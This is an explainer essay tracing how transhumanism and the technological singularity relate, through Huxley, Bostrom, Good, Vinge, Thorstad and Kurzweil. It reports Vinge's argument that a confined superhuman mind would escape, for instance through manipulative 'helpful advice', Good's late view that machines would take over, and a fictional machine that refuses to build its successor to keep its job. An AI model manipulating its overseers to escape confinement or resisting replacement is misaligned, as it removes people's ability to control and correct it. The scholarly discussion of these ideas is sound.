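# Transhumanism and the Technological Singularity: How the Two Ideas Are Related

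## What are transhumanism and the singularity, and what does each mean by transcendence?

Transhumanism is the view that it is possible and desirable to use technology to fundamentally improve the human condition, including by changing human biology. Its supporters hope for much longer lives, freedom from most disease, and minds more capable than any people have now. The technological singularity is a predicted period in which greater-than-human intelligence makes change so rapid or so strange that present models of the future fail. The two ideas developed close together in the late twentieth century, and many of the same people have written about both. Writers on each idea speak of transcending the human, but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

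### What transhumanists want

The word "transhumanism" is older than the movement. In his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, the British biologist Julian Huxley argued that human beings had become responsible for the future course of evolution on earth, whether they liked it or not. He compared them to a man who finds himself managing director of the biggest business there is. Huxley saw their job as realising human possibilities as fully as they could, and he thought that most people developed only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual capacity. He believed that the whole species could now rise above the ordinary, as scattered individuals had before, and he suggested calling this belief transhumanism: "man remaining man, but transcending himself", by realising new possibilities of his own nature.

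Huxley's means were mild. He wanted better education, a healthier social environment, towns that were not ugly, a policy to slow population growth, and training in spiritual experience, which he supposed people could learn much as they learn dancing or tennis. He proposed no implants or thinking machines. Yet he ended by predicting that, once enough people held the new belief, the species would be on the threshold of an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Pekin man, the fossil hominid found near Beijing. Such a change seems hard to reconcile with "man remaining man".

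The philosopher Max More, who had founded the extropian current of transhumanism with Tom Bell in the late 1980s, introduced the term again in 1990. He reports that Huxley's earlier use of it came to light only years later. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (More, 2013) repeats his original definition, which covers outlooks whose holders want intelligent life to keep evolving, and to evolve faster, until it has left its present human form and limits behind. This is to happen through science and technology, guided by "life-promoting principles and values."

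More drops Huxley's reassurance and treats human nature as one point on an evolutionary pathway, to which nobody owes loyalty. He thinks people who apply technology to themselves thoughtfully and boldly can become posthuman, meaning they would no longer age or fall ill, would choose their own physical form, and would think far better than anyone does today. More also counts psychological methods and the design of organisations and economies as technology, so his programme keeps some of Huxley's.

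A third definition, from *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), has become the standard one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the FAQ on behalf of the World Transhumanist Association, drawing on contributions from close to a hundred people. It first defines transhumanism as a movement that affirms the "possibility and desirability" of using reason to fundamentally improve the human condition, especially by developing technologies that would end ageing and greatly enhance human capacities, and by making them widely available. The second meaning is the study of the promises and dangers of such technologies, and of the ethics of using them. In an earlier essay, *What is Transhumanism?* (1998), Bostrom wrote that transhumanists reject an assumption made by traditional futurologists and nearly all political thinkers, that the human condition is constant even though wealth, tools and culture may change.

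Both halves of "possibility and desirability" matter. The Oxford English Dictionary added the word in 2008 and, according to IEET's *OED adds "transhumanism"*, defined it as a belief that the human race "can evolve beyond its current limitations", especially through science and technology. This definition covers possibility but not desirability, so someone who thought humanity could remake itself and campaigned to stop it would count as a transhumanist under the dictionary's definition but as an opponent under the FAQ's.

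### Three predictions under one name

The first recorded use of "singularity" for a turning point in human history is in *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay by Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a mathematician and his friend, about how technology was progressing ever faster and changing how people live. Things seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x has no value at x = 0 and grows without limit as x shrinks towards 0.

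Ulam described the conversation in a single sentence, without a date or an argument, and his wording leaves open which of the two men chose the word. He did not mention superhuman machines, although von Neumann spent his last years on computers and the theory of automata. In *Technological Singularity*, the essay that made the term famous, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) concluded that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not the creation of a superhuman intellect. Ulam's context favours that reading. In the preceding sentence, he quotes von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose its scientific curiosity and turn to entirely different things, a change of interests that would not require a new kind of mind.

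Vinge, by contrast, saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Other writers used the word differently, and by 2007 it had several meanings that people often conflated. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence, distinguished three of them in a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

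**Accelerating change.** The core claim is that new technology speeds up further technological development, while people intuitively expect change to be linear. If computers double in power every eighteen months, ten doublings in fifteen years make them about a thousand times more powerful. Someone who expects the next fifteen years to add only as much computing power as the last fifteen will predict roughly a doubling, which is too low by a factor of about five hundred. The strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Yudkowsky's leading example of an advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

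The **event horizon** view is named after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess as well as it did.

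The chess example supports only a weaker claim, however. A novice who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict, with some confidence, that it will win, because the novice knows that winning is its aim. Concluding that minds smarter than ours would be "absolutely unpredictable" also requires assuming that their aims would be as obscure as their methods. That may be true, but it does not follow from superior intelligence alone.

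The **intelligence explosion**, described by the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, is a runaway rise in intelligence produced by minds that can design better minds. Yudkowsky gives the example of people with brain-computer interfaces, who would be smarter than people without them and would probably use some of that intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. The core claim is only that this feedback loop would exist. The strong claim is about how powerful the loop would be, which Yudkowsky describes using the arithmetic of a nuclear chain reaction.

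Let *k* be the average number of further improvements, of similar size, that each improvement triggers. One improvement leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*², and so on. If *k* is 0.9, the series adds up to ten improvements and then peters out. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred, and growth continues until it meets a physical limit. The strong claim is that *k* is greater than one. The core claim doesn't guarantee this, because a loop can exist and still die out. There may also be more than one loop. Forethought's more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three: improving AI software, improving chip technology, and expanding chip production. The delays are shortest for software, since a developer only needs to train a new model, and longest for production, which requires building factories. An explosion that needed all three loops would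 differ from one that ran on software alone.

Yudkowsky's main point was that the three core claims support one another but the three strong claims conflict. The strong claims are that everything can be dated precisely, that the future is impenetrable, and that the runaway will be sudden. For example, someone might forecast 2099 by extending the historical trend in computing power past the arrival of superhuman AI. On the strong event-horizon view, this can't work because no human can predict what a superhuman mind will do. On the strong explosion view, the forecast gets the speed wrong, because progress would by then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

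Bostrom made a similar distinction in the FAQ. He described the singularity as a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast that the world might change almost beyond recognition within months, days or even hours. Some people add that nobody can predict what comes afterwards, but Bostrom replied that unpredictability is logically distinct from abruptness and needs its own argument. The extropians once used an even more modest definition, in which the singularity is the time when technological development is fastest, just before it begins to slow. Yudkowsky quoted this definition and rejected it because it gives no reason to care about that moment.

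### A hope and a forecast

Transhumanism is mainly a claim about what is good and possible, while the singularity is a claim about what will happen. More says that transhumanists take from the Enlightenment an emphasis on the possibility and desirability of progress, "not its inevitability", and that they need not expect a future free of dangers.

A person can therefore accept either idea and reject the other. A physician who works to slow ageing and expects artificial intelligence to level off well below genius may be a transhumanist. Someone else may expect an intelligence explosion within the decade and dread it. Bostrom reported that transhumanists "differ widely" in the probability they assign to Vinge's scenario. He listed seven strands within the movement, including singularitarianism, whose members concentrate on creating smarter-than-human intelligence and making it ethical.

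The separation is not complete, because calling something possible is already a claim about the world, and transhumanists usually go further. *What is Transhumanism?*, the current version of the FAQ, says it is "almost inevitable" that people will one day be able to choose to become posthuman, provided that civilisation continues to prosper. It also reports that the vast majority of transhumanists expect superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, in less than a hundred years. Both are forecasts, but the first predicts only that people will have an option, without specifying a date or speed, and the second describes what most transhumanists believe. Natasha Vita-More's *Philosophies of Transhumanism* is even more cautious about prediction, and describes transhumanist foresight as the exploration of plausible trajectories rather than fixed outcomes.

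### Going past a limit, and going out of sight

In the more modest sense, transcendence means going beyond limits such as ageing, the capacity of human memory and the range of human hearing. A person or a species can do this one limit at a time, by steps of any size, and can judge each step by ordinary standards. The current FAQ relies on this sense when it denies that success is "an all-or-nothing matter". It argues that people can still have healthier lives if medicine never delivers immortality, and that surgeons may still learn to store organs for transplant if nobody ever revives a frozen body. More's extropian principle of perpetual progress uses the same sense. He describes a continual process of overcoming constraints and says explicitly that its aim is not a state of perfection.

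Transcendence can also mean a break, a passage into a condition so different that people before it cannot understand or evaluate it. Vinge described the singularity this way, comparing the coming change to the gulf between humans and the lower animals and calling the singularity a point where "our old models must be discarded". He also hoped that humans might cross over themselves through intelligence amplification, raising human intelligence through interfaces, networks or biology instead of building a separate machine mind. He wrote that this route would allow "our participation in a kind of transcendence".

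Transhumanists describe the second kind of transcendence, a break, as well as the first. Huxley's Pekin man suggests such a break. Bostrom wrote that posthumans may have concerns that present people "cannot fathom", and that attempts to describe their world in detail will probably fail. Yet he also thought that humans could become posthuman through many small augmentations, and that living a healthy life of indefinite length, while accumulating memories and skills, would probably be enough. Small steps can therefore add up to a break. Each generation might understand the next quite well, and the first might still find the hundredth incomprehensible. A singularity would compress all of that change into a single lifetime, or a single week. It might also change who transcends. Transhumanists hope that human beings will transcend their limits, whereas an intelligence explosion could take place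 entirely among machines while humans stayed as they were.

Transcendence also has an older, religious sense. Dante coined the Italian verb *trasumanar*, to pass beyond the human, for his ascent into heaven in the *Divine Comedy*, and added that words could not convey the experience. According to *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016), the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall wrote in 1940 of "transhumanism" in St Paul, meaning the human capacity to go beyond the human condition to meet God. Huxley, who had used the word in a lecture by 1951, may have picked it up from Lighthall, but this is conjecture. The religious sense resembles the break in that the destination lies past ordinary understanding. It differs in that the destination is God, and Bostrom says explicitly that transhumanists rely on no supernatural power and look for results in this world.

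If transhumanism is a hope and the singularity a forecast, a transhumanist should be able to give up the forecast and keep the hope. Whether that is possible depends on how much of the hope requires superhuman intelligence. Keeping the forecast also creates a difficulty, because transhumanists want the human condition to improve, and it is hard to see how anyone could call a change an improvement if no one now alive could evaluate the result. But a transhumanist who rejects any radical break from the present human condition, and wants only longer lives and sharper memories, has to explain how that differs from what humanists have always wanted, apart from the tools.

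## What did Good and Vinge claim, and was either proposing a transhumanist programme?

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. His long paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes the intelligence explosion in only a few lines, now famous, near the start, where he asks whether the first machine to outdo people would be worth its enormous cost. Most of the paper deals with how the brain might store memories and meanings, because Good thought such a machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network.

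### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because the definition says "all", a machine that proved theorems and wrote poetry better than anyone but could not design a computer would not qualify.

His next premise is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design machines far better than people do. Since people managed to design that machine, it should be able to design a better one, unless it is already as good as a machine can be. The argument is sound up to this point.

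Good then concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. This does not follow from his premises, which establish one improvement, and perhaps a second, but not how large each improvement will be compared with the one before. The gains might shrink at every step until they hardly mattered, as they do in Yudkowsky's chain-reaction arithmetic when each improvement triggers fewer than one further improvement.

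Good's 1965 argument gives no rate of growth. He had been slightly more definite in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), where he expected fields such as medicine to make "giant strides every month" and explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than any science had ever moved.

Good's argument also depends on someone building the first ultraintelligent machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that if one could be built, an ultraintelligent machine could be built for twice the cost.

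His 1962 essay gives the reasoning behind this optimism. Evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, and only about a million of those years were spent in human form, so the hardest task might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Building one with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, but one with the infant Newton's would cost only a small percentage more again. By 1965 Good had replaced the lizard with an ape. This reasoning gives some support to the idea that the distance from an average person to a genius is short. It is much weaker evidence about the distance from a genius to something far beyond any genius, because evolution has never produced such a thing.

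Good also considered a machine that refused to design its successor because it did not want to lose its job, a plot he had read in a science fiction story. He replied that such a machine could improve itself instead by gradually acquiring new equipment.

The last step, which people quote most often, is that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last thing people ever had to invent, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. This proviso applies only to the claim about inventions, since the explosion would happen whether or not the machine was docile. If it was not, people would urgently need at least one more invention, a means of control, and would have to devise it without the machine's help. Good did not explain how anyone could check that a machine was docile before relying on its advice about controlling it.

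Good was too optimistic about dates. In 1962 he guessed 1978, "for what it is worth", and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

### Machines that improve machines

As of late 2026, Good's premise about design holds in part. AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research, including work on the next generation of systems. Machines began to help design machines while people still surpassed them at some kinds of work, whereas Good had expected ultraintelligence to come first.

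Better algorithms account for much of the recent growth in what AI models can do. This favours Good's argument, because software is the fastest of the three loops that Forethought distinguished. But AI research also needs a lot of computing power, so it also depends on the slower loops. The feedback that Good described therefore exists, but people and chip plants are still part of it, and it has not yet left human intelligence far behind.

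The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such a loop would produce runaway growth in intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) is willing to assume that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the hypothesis that machine intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

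Thorstad first argues that those who expect sustained growth of this kind bear the burden of proof. Such growth would be extraordinary, so they need many excellent reasons to expect it, and showing that nothing rules it out is not enough. Rapid growth often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026 if the pattern continued. In 2019, however, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

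He also argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Computer hardware shows the same pattern. Thorstad describes Moore's law as a doubling of hardware capacity every two years. Chips kept improving at that pace between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry put far more money and labour into research, as the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen.

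A defender of Good can use the same figures in reply. Forty-three years contain about twenty-one doublings, so an eighteenfold fall means that each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more research than the one before. With a fixed number of researchers, progress would have slowed, but in Good's loop the machines are the researchers. Suppose that doubling their ability also doubles the research they complete in a month. The next doubling then needs 1.14 times as much research, but the machines work twice as fast, so it takes 57 per cent as long. After a doubling that took two years, the next would take under fourteen months and the one after that about eight. On these assumptions, progress would slow only if each doubling needed more than twice as much research as the one before.

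This reply's weak point is its assumption that research speeds up in proportion to ability. Much of research is waiting for experiments to finish, equipment to arrive or factories to open. If doubling the machines' ability increased their monthly output by only a tenth, the next doubling would take about 4 per cent longer than the last, and growth would slow down instead of exploding. Transistor counts are also a poor measure of intelligence. Yudkowsky began a later study of the intelligence explosion with Good's paragraph and treated the returns on reinvesting intelligence as an open problem, which seems right.

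Thorstad therefore has a good case against the word "unquestionably", but falling research productivity doesn't by itself show that the loop would die out. Good's claim is also more modest than the one Thorstad attacks. If machines became far better than people at every kind of research and then stopped improving, Thorstad would be right that growth would not be sustained, but human intelligence would still be far behind.

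### What Good expected for human beings

Good's 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." To value the machine, Good cites an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He suggests valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he adds that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might instead become redundant. He also asks whether the machine could feel pain, and whether it would be right to dismantle it once obsolete.

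In all of this, the machine helps or harms people without changing what they are. Good predicts that the explosion will transform society "in an unimaginable way", but in discussing the machine's value he doesn't suggest that it would make anyone cleverer or longer-lived. He comes closest when discussing the years before the machine arrives, when he thinks the best intellectual work may come from people and computers in a very close relationship. Others called such a relationship "symbiotic", but he preferred "biomechanical".

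Good's examples are modest, dividing work between a person and a computer without changing the person. A mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper", as his colleague M. H. A. Newman had suggested in 1946. A chess player might leave routine calculation to the machine and supply the imagination. Good hoped that by about 1980 such partnerships would do well enough to attract large grants for further development.

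Good had written in 1962 about changing people themselves. He admitted that machine intelligence might reach a ceiling, leaving computers that stored and retrieved information brilliantly but wrote uninspired music. In that case, he wrote, the main hope of an explosive development in the arts and sciences would lie with "specially bred men and women". He suggested that the ceiling might last only until these geniuses began working on it.

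Good was proposing to enhance human beings by controlling who has children with whom, and he referred readers to an article called "The absolute weapon" for more on the subject. This proposal is as close as he comes to a transhumanist idea, but it was his second choice, since he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. He valued the geniuses for the discoveries they would make, and did not discuss whether the life he planned for them would be good.

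In the same essay, Good says that the machines will eliminate disease. Transhumanists would count this as a triumph, but Good mentions it as a cause of overpopulation, one of the problems that the machines would create and then have to help solve.

Late in life Good apparently changed his mind about how things would end. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from documentary filmmaker James Barrat's book about artificial intelligence, quotes a biography that Good wrote of himself in the third person. The IEEE Computer Society had asked him for it when it gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but his former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave Barrat a copy. In it, Good recalls his opening sentence about the survival of man and says he now suspects that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He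 thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings.

A few lines that reached the public through one writer are weak evidence for how Good's views developed over more than thirty years. They do suggest that he still believed in very powerful machines, since he expected machines to take over, but had lost hope that people could keep them under control.

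He had also long worried about international competition. In 1962 he wanted a single machine under United Nations control, because rival machines might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would hold a summit by satellite and decide to join, which he called a possible route to world government. By 1998 he no longer expected the rivalry to end so well.

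### Vinge's four routes

Vinge (1993) quoted Good's argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium and complained that Good had described the runaway growth of machine intelligence without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The complaint is a little unfair, because Good had raised the possibility that the human race would become redundant, though he gave it only a sentence and Vinge built an essay around it. When Vinge annotated the essay in 2003, he looked at Good's paper again and found it more insightful than the passage he had quoted, particularly on partnerships between people and machines.

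His most important addition to Good's argument was that a machine need not be the first to surpass us. Vinge listed four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Someone might develop a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users could reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
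- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Better interfaces and better biology would enhance people, but a standalone computer would not. It is unclear whether a network would, because its users would be part of the new intelligence but might not become wiser themselves.

Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since any one of them would be enough. But the routes are not fully independent, because a long halt in hardware progress would have delayed all four. He noted in 1993 that all except the biological route relied on better computer hardware, and he later added that biology relied on it too, if less directly.

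The steady improvement of hardware was also the main basis for his forecast. He expected the event within thirty years. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be "surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". In 2003 he still thought this range reasonable. As of December 2026, four years of it remain.

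The dates were close to a common opinion of the time. At a workshop on thinking machines in August 1992, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the human brain between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case computers could be short of the brain's power by a factor of ten billion. Vinge accepted that if this second minority was right, the singularity might never happen. In that case, he thought, hardware would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further progress. People would probably see the result as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

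In his 2003 notes, Vinge added what he then considered the strongest objection, that people might build powerful enough hardware but never learn to organise it. He proposed a half-serious law that the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would then add the same amount to what software can do, so hardware a thousand times better would bring only about ten such additions. This is a version of the diminishing returns on which Thorstad later based his case. Vinge thought progress on large software projects would be one of the most important trends to watch.

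However, Vinge did not think anyone could prevent the singularity if it was possible. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that banned such advances would only ensure that someone else made them first. Good gave much the same reason in his 1998 note.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from a stronger kind. He used the weak kind to argue against the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do, which would give the prisoner a year to plan for every half-minute outside. He had little doubt that the prisoner would escape, perhaps by offering "helpful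 advice" that also led to their release. He was no more hopeful about building rules into the machine, because he expected that any rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals.

Strong superhumanity is a difference in the quality of thought, though Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. He plainly thought not, although he allowed that a cleverly rewired dog's mind might be different. He believed that much speculation about superintelligence was based only on the weak kind, and that the strong kind was a better guide to life after the singularity.

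The distinction matters for anyone who hopes to be enhanced. A person who became weakly superhuman would work much faster, but her friends would still recognise her and she would want much the same things as before. If she became strongly superhuman, she might be as far above her old friends as they are above a dog. Vinge's comparison shows that speed alone may not turn one kind of mind into another, but not that a kind of mind exists as far above ours as ours is above a dog's. He relied on analogy for that claim.

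### Why Vinge hoped for amplification

Vinge thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence was a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building a mind from nothing. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human brain, and that adding to something that works should be easier than discovering what we are and then building all of it. He also thought that amplification was already under way, though most of its developers hadn't noticed. He claimed that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

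Vinge wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, to encourage research on such teams, and he wanted decision-support programs to take guidance from their users as well as give it. He also proposed direct links to the brain. He thought a link that carried even 100 bits a second into the brain would greatly help stroke patients. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes very precisely. Since an adult brain probably couldn't use an extra channel of that size, Vinge suggested adding one while a brain was still forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos.

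Vinge had hoped that amplification would be a clearly safer way to reach the singularity, since people would take part in it themselves, but by the end of his discussion he was no longer sure. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have taught human beings to treat competition as deadly, and that enhanced people would keep this tendency. He thought a mind that engineers built from scratch might be much kinder than one descended from animals with fangs and talons. He concluded only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options.

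Vinge thought that enhanced minds might be dangerous because something human would survive in them. This is awkward for transhumanists, who usually count that survival in favour of enhancement. Vinge suggested that an artificial mind could be gentler, but a mind without our aggression might also lack our sympathy, which evolution gave us too.

### The best case and the immortal mind

Near the end of the essay, Vinge asks what people would want if they could tailor the singularity to their most extravagant hopes. He answers that humans would "become their own successors", and that knowledge of their roots would temper whatever injustice occurred. Anyone who preferred to stay unaltered would be treated kindly, and perhaps even given the appearance of being master to godlike slaves. Progress would continue, and people could live for as long as they could make the universe last.

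It is hard to imagine a more transhumanist wish list. Vinge drew it up in order to show that getting everything on it would still leave a problem, which he developed in an argument about immortality:

1. A mind that stays at the same capacity cannot live for ever. After a few thousand years it would seem more like a tape playing in a loop than a person.
2. To live indefinitely, then, a mind has to keep growing.
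3. Once it has grown great enough, it may look back and have little fellow-feeling with the person it used to be.

Vinge put the last step as a question. He granted that the later being would be everything the original had been, and vastly more. But he thought its relation to the original would be more like new life growing gradually out of old life than like one person carrying on.

The first step is weaker than it looks. A memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the visible universe, so a brain would not have to repeat itself within a few thousand years for lack of new states. Vinge must have meant this as a psychological claim, that a person with fixed abilities would run out of things that were new to her in any way she cared about.

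Even then she might escape the tape loop by forgetting. If she lost most of her memories every few centuries, she could enjoy the same novels again as if for the first time. But she still could not hope to live for ever as the same person, because after enough forgetting she would have no more in common with her first self than Vinge's vastly expanded mind has with its own.

The last step is also open to question. Adults have outgrown the infants they once were in almost every respect, and few regard this as a kind of death. At each stage of growth, a person can care about the next stage and remember the one before, and some people will think that survival requires only this. Vinge's argument is a serious difficulty for those who want the person who enjoys the distant future to share their character and loves.

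This difficulty also does not depend on the singularity. An intelligence explosion might bring it on sooner, but if medicine cured ageing and computers stayed as they are, people would still face the same choice after a few thousand years. Transhumanists often present a longer life as one of their more modest aims, but if Vinge is right, anyone who pursues it far enough becomes a different kind of being.

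### Too different for good and evil

Vinge expected the new minds to communicate at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. He asked what would happen when pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and when a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought the new era would be strange "no matter how cleverly and benignly" people brought it about.

Vinge wrote that from one angle this future fits many of our happiest dreams, since people would have unlimited time and could truly know one another. From another angle, it looks a lot like his worst case. He had said earlier that extinction might not be the scariest possibility, and had imagined minds of roughly human ability working as components inside larger ones. Some of these components would have a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital today. It may be hard to distinguish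 a mind that merges happily with others from one that has become somebody else's component, perhaps even for the mind itself.

Vinge did not pick one view. He concluded that the new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds joined by narrow channels such as speech. If a thief merged with three honest people, for example, the resulting mind might remember both committing the theft and being shocked by it. Our ideas about punishment and forgiveness would give no clear verdict, because they apply to a single person who did the deed and is still around to answer for it.

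Vinge thought that some notions of ethics would still apply, and suggested that there might be rules for distinguishing self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. He also recalled a "Meta-Golden Rule" of treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He attributed it to Good, but could not find where Good had stated it. Vinge believed that much of what people value, including knowledge and memory, need never be lost.

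This last remark is hard to reconcile with Vinge's doubt about good and evil. If knowledge and memory will still be worth keeping, then at least some present values apply to the new era, and people can use them to compare outcomes. His own worst case, a mind enslaved as a signal processor, is also bad by ordinary standards, and he expected readers to see that without a new ethics.

### Forecasts with a wish inside

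Good was not proposing a transhumanist programme. He wanted people to build a machine because he thought they might not survive without it, and his plan for breeding geniuses was a backup in case the machine fell short. A humanist of the time could have accepted almost everything Good hoped for humanity in his 1965 paper.

Vinge is harder to classify. He thought fundamental enhancement was possible and listed research that would bring it closer, and in his best case humans became something greater. He also revealed a personal interest. While describing a future in which benevolent machine gods granted every safe wish, he remarked in parentheses that one of his wishes "might be to become one of them".

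But Vinge did not argue that people ought to bring the singularity about. In his abstract, he asked whether such progress is avoidable and, if not, whether people can guide events so that they survive. He argued that nobody can prevent or contain the event, then raised amplification as one possible answer. He compared the people of his time to someone about to start an avalanche, who can choose where to push first but doesn't know which push is right. He admitted that he would be more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away than from twenty.

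In his 2003 notes, Vinge thought that people's chance of guiding events might depend on how fast they happened. A "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control took a few hundred hours, would be very hard to plan for, and the worst kind might come from an arms race between two nations. A "soft takeoff" lasting decades, or more than a century, would leave time for careful experiment and give people a much better chance of changing along with their machines, since recovering from brain surgery alone could take as long as a hard takeoff.

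## How does Kurzweil make the singularity the means of human transcendence?

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil joins transhumanism to the singularity more tightly than Good or Vinge did. Vinge had hoped that people might survive the singularity and perhaps take part in it, but Kurzweil thinks it is how they will get what transhumanists want. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his best-known book, Kurzweil (2005) promises that people will use the singularity to transcend the biological limits of their bodies and minds. He says they will live as long as they want, fully understand human thinking, and vastly extend it.

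Four years earlier, Kurzweil (2001) had gone further in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, writing that the purpose of life is to evolve and that the singularity is therefore "the goal of our civilization." He insisted that he expected the singularity for commercial reasons, not because it was this goal. Whenever his own company made its speech-recognition software slightly more intelligent, sales rose, and he thought that millions of such small improvements would lead to machines smarter than people.

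### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil applies his law to evolution in general, and he counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution. The law describes two feedback loops. In the first, each stage of evolution produces the tools that create the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design better ones. This makes capability grow exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in each equal period. In the second, people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which makes the growth rate itself rise.

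His best evidence comes from computing. He plotted how much computing speed a thousand dollars would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth gives a straight line, but his points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

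He also makes the much broader claim that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. He concludes that the twenty-first century will contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This figure results if each decade is credited with the rate reached at its end, so the first counts as twenty years, the second as forty, and the tenth as 10,240. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is nearer 15,000. A more serious problem is that nobody knows how to measure a year of progress. Computing can be measured in calculations per second per dollar, but nobody has a unit for comparing the invention of printing with the invention of the web.

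### When one curve flattens

Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth in any single technology eventually stops, just as rabbits in a new habitat multiply only until they run out of food. He expects each technology to follow an S-shaped curve of slow growth, then rapid growth, then a plateau. But he argues that overall growth continues because another technology then takes over. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, so Moore's law was the fifth such curve. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. In questions and answers written for his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil adds that when engineers can see the end of one approach coming, they put more effort into finding the next.

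This is a good answer for computing. TWiT's *Beyond AGI* reports Kurzweil's more recent figure, a 75 quadrillion-fold increase in calculations per constant dollar since 1939. That is about 56 doublings, or one every eighteen months for some 85 years.

It is less convincing as a law about technology in general. Four successful handovers in one industry do not guarantee a fifth, and other industries have done worse. Airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. A LessWrong *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* says that he seems to have cherry-picked his examples and that he leaves out many technologies that have violated his law.

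The second feedback loop also requires more and more money. Thorstad takes the growing research spending behind Moore's law as evidence that progress gets harder, while Kurzweil treats it as part of the law. Both descriptions fit the past, but an industry can't increase its share of the world economy forever. Kurzweil's argument therefore requires the economy to accelerate too, which he predicts.

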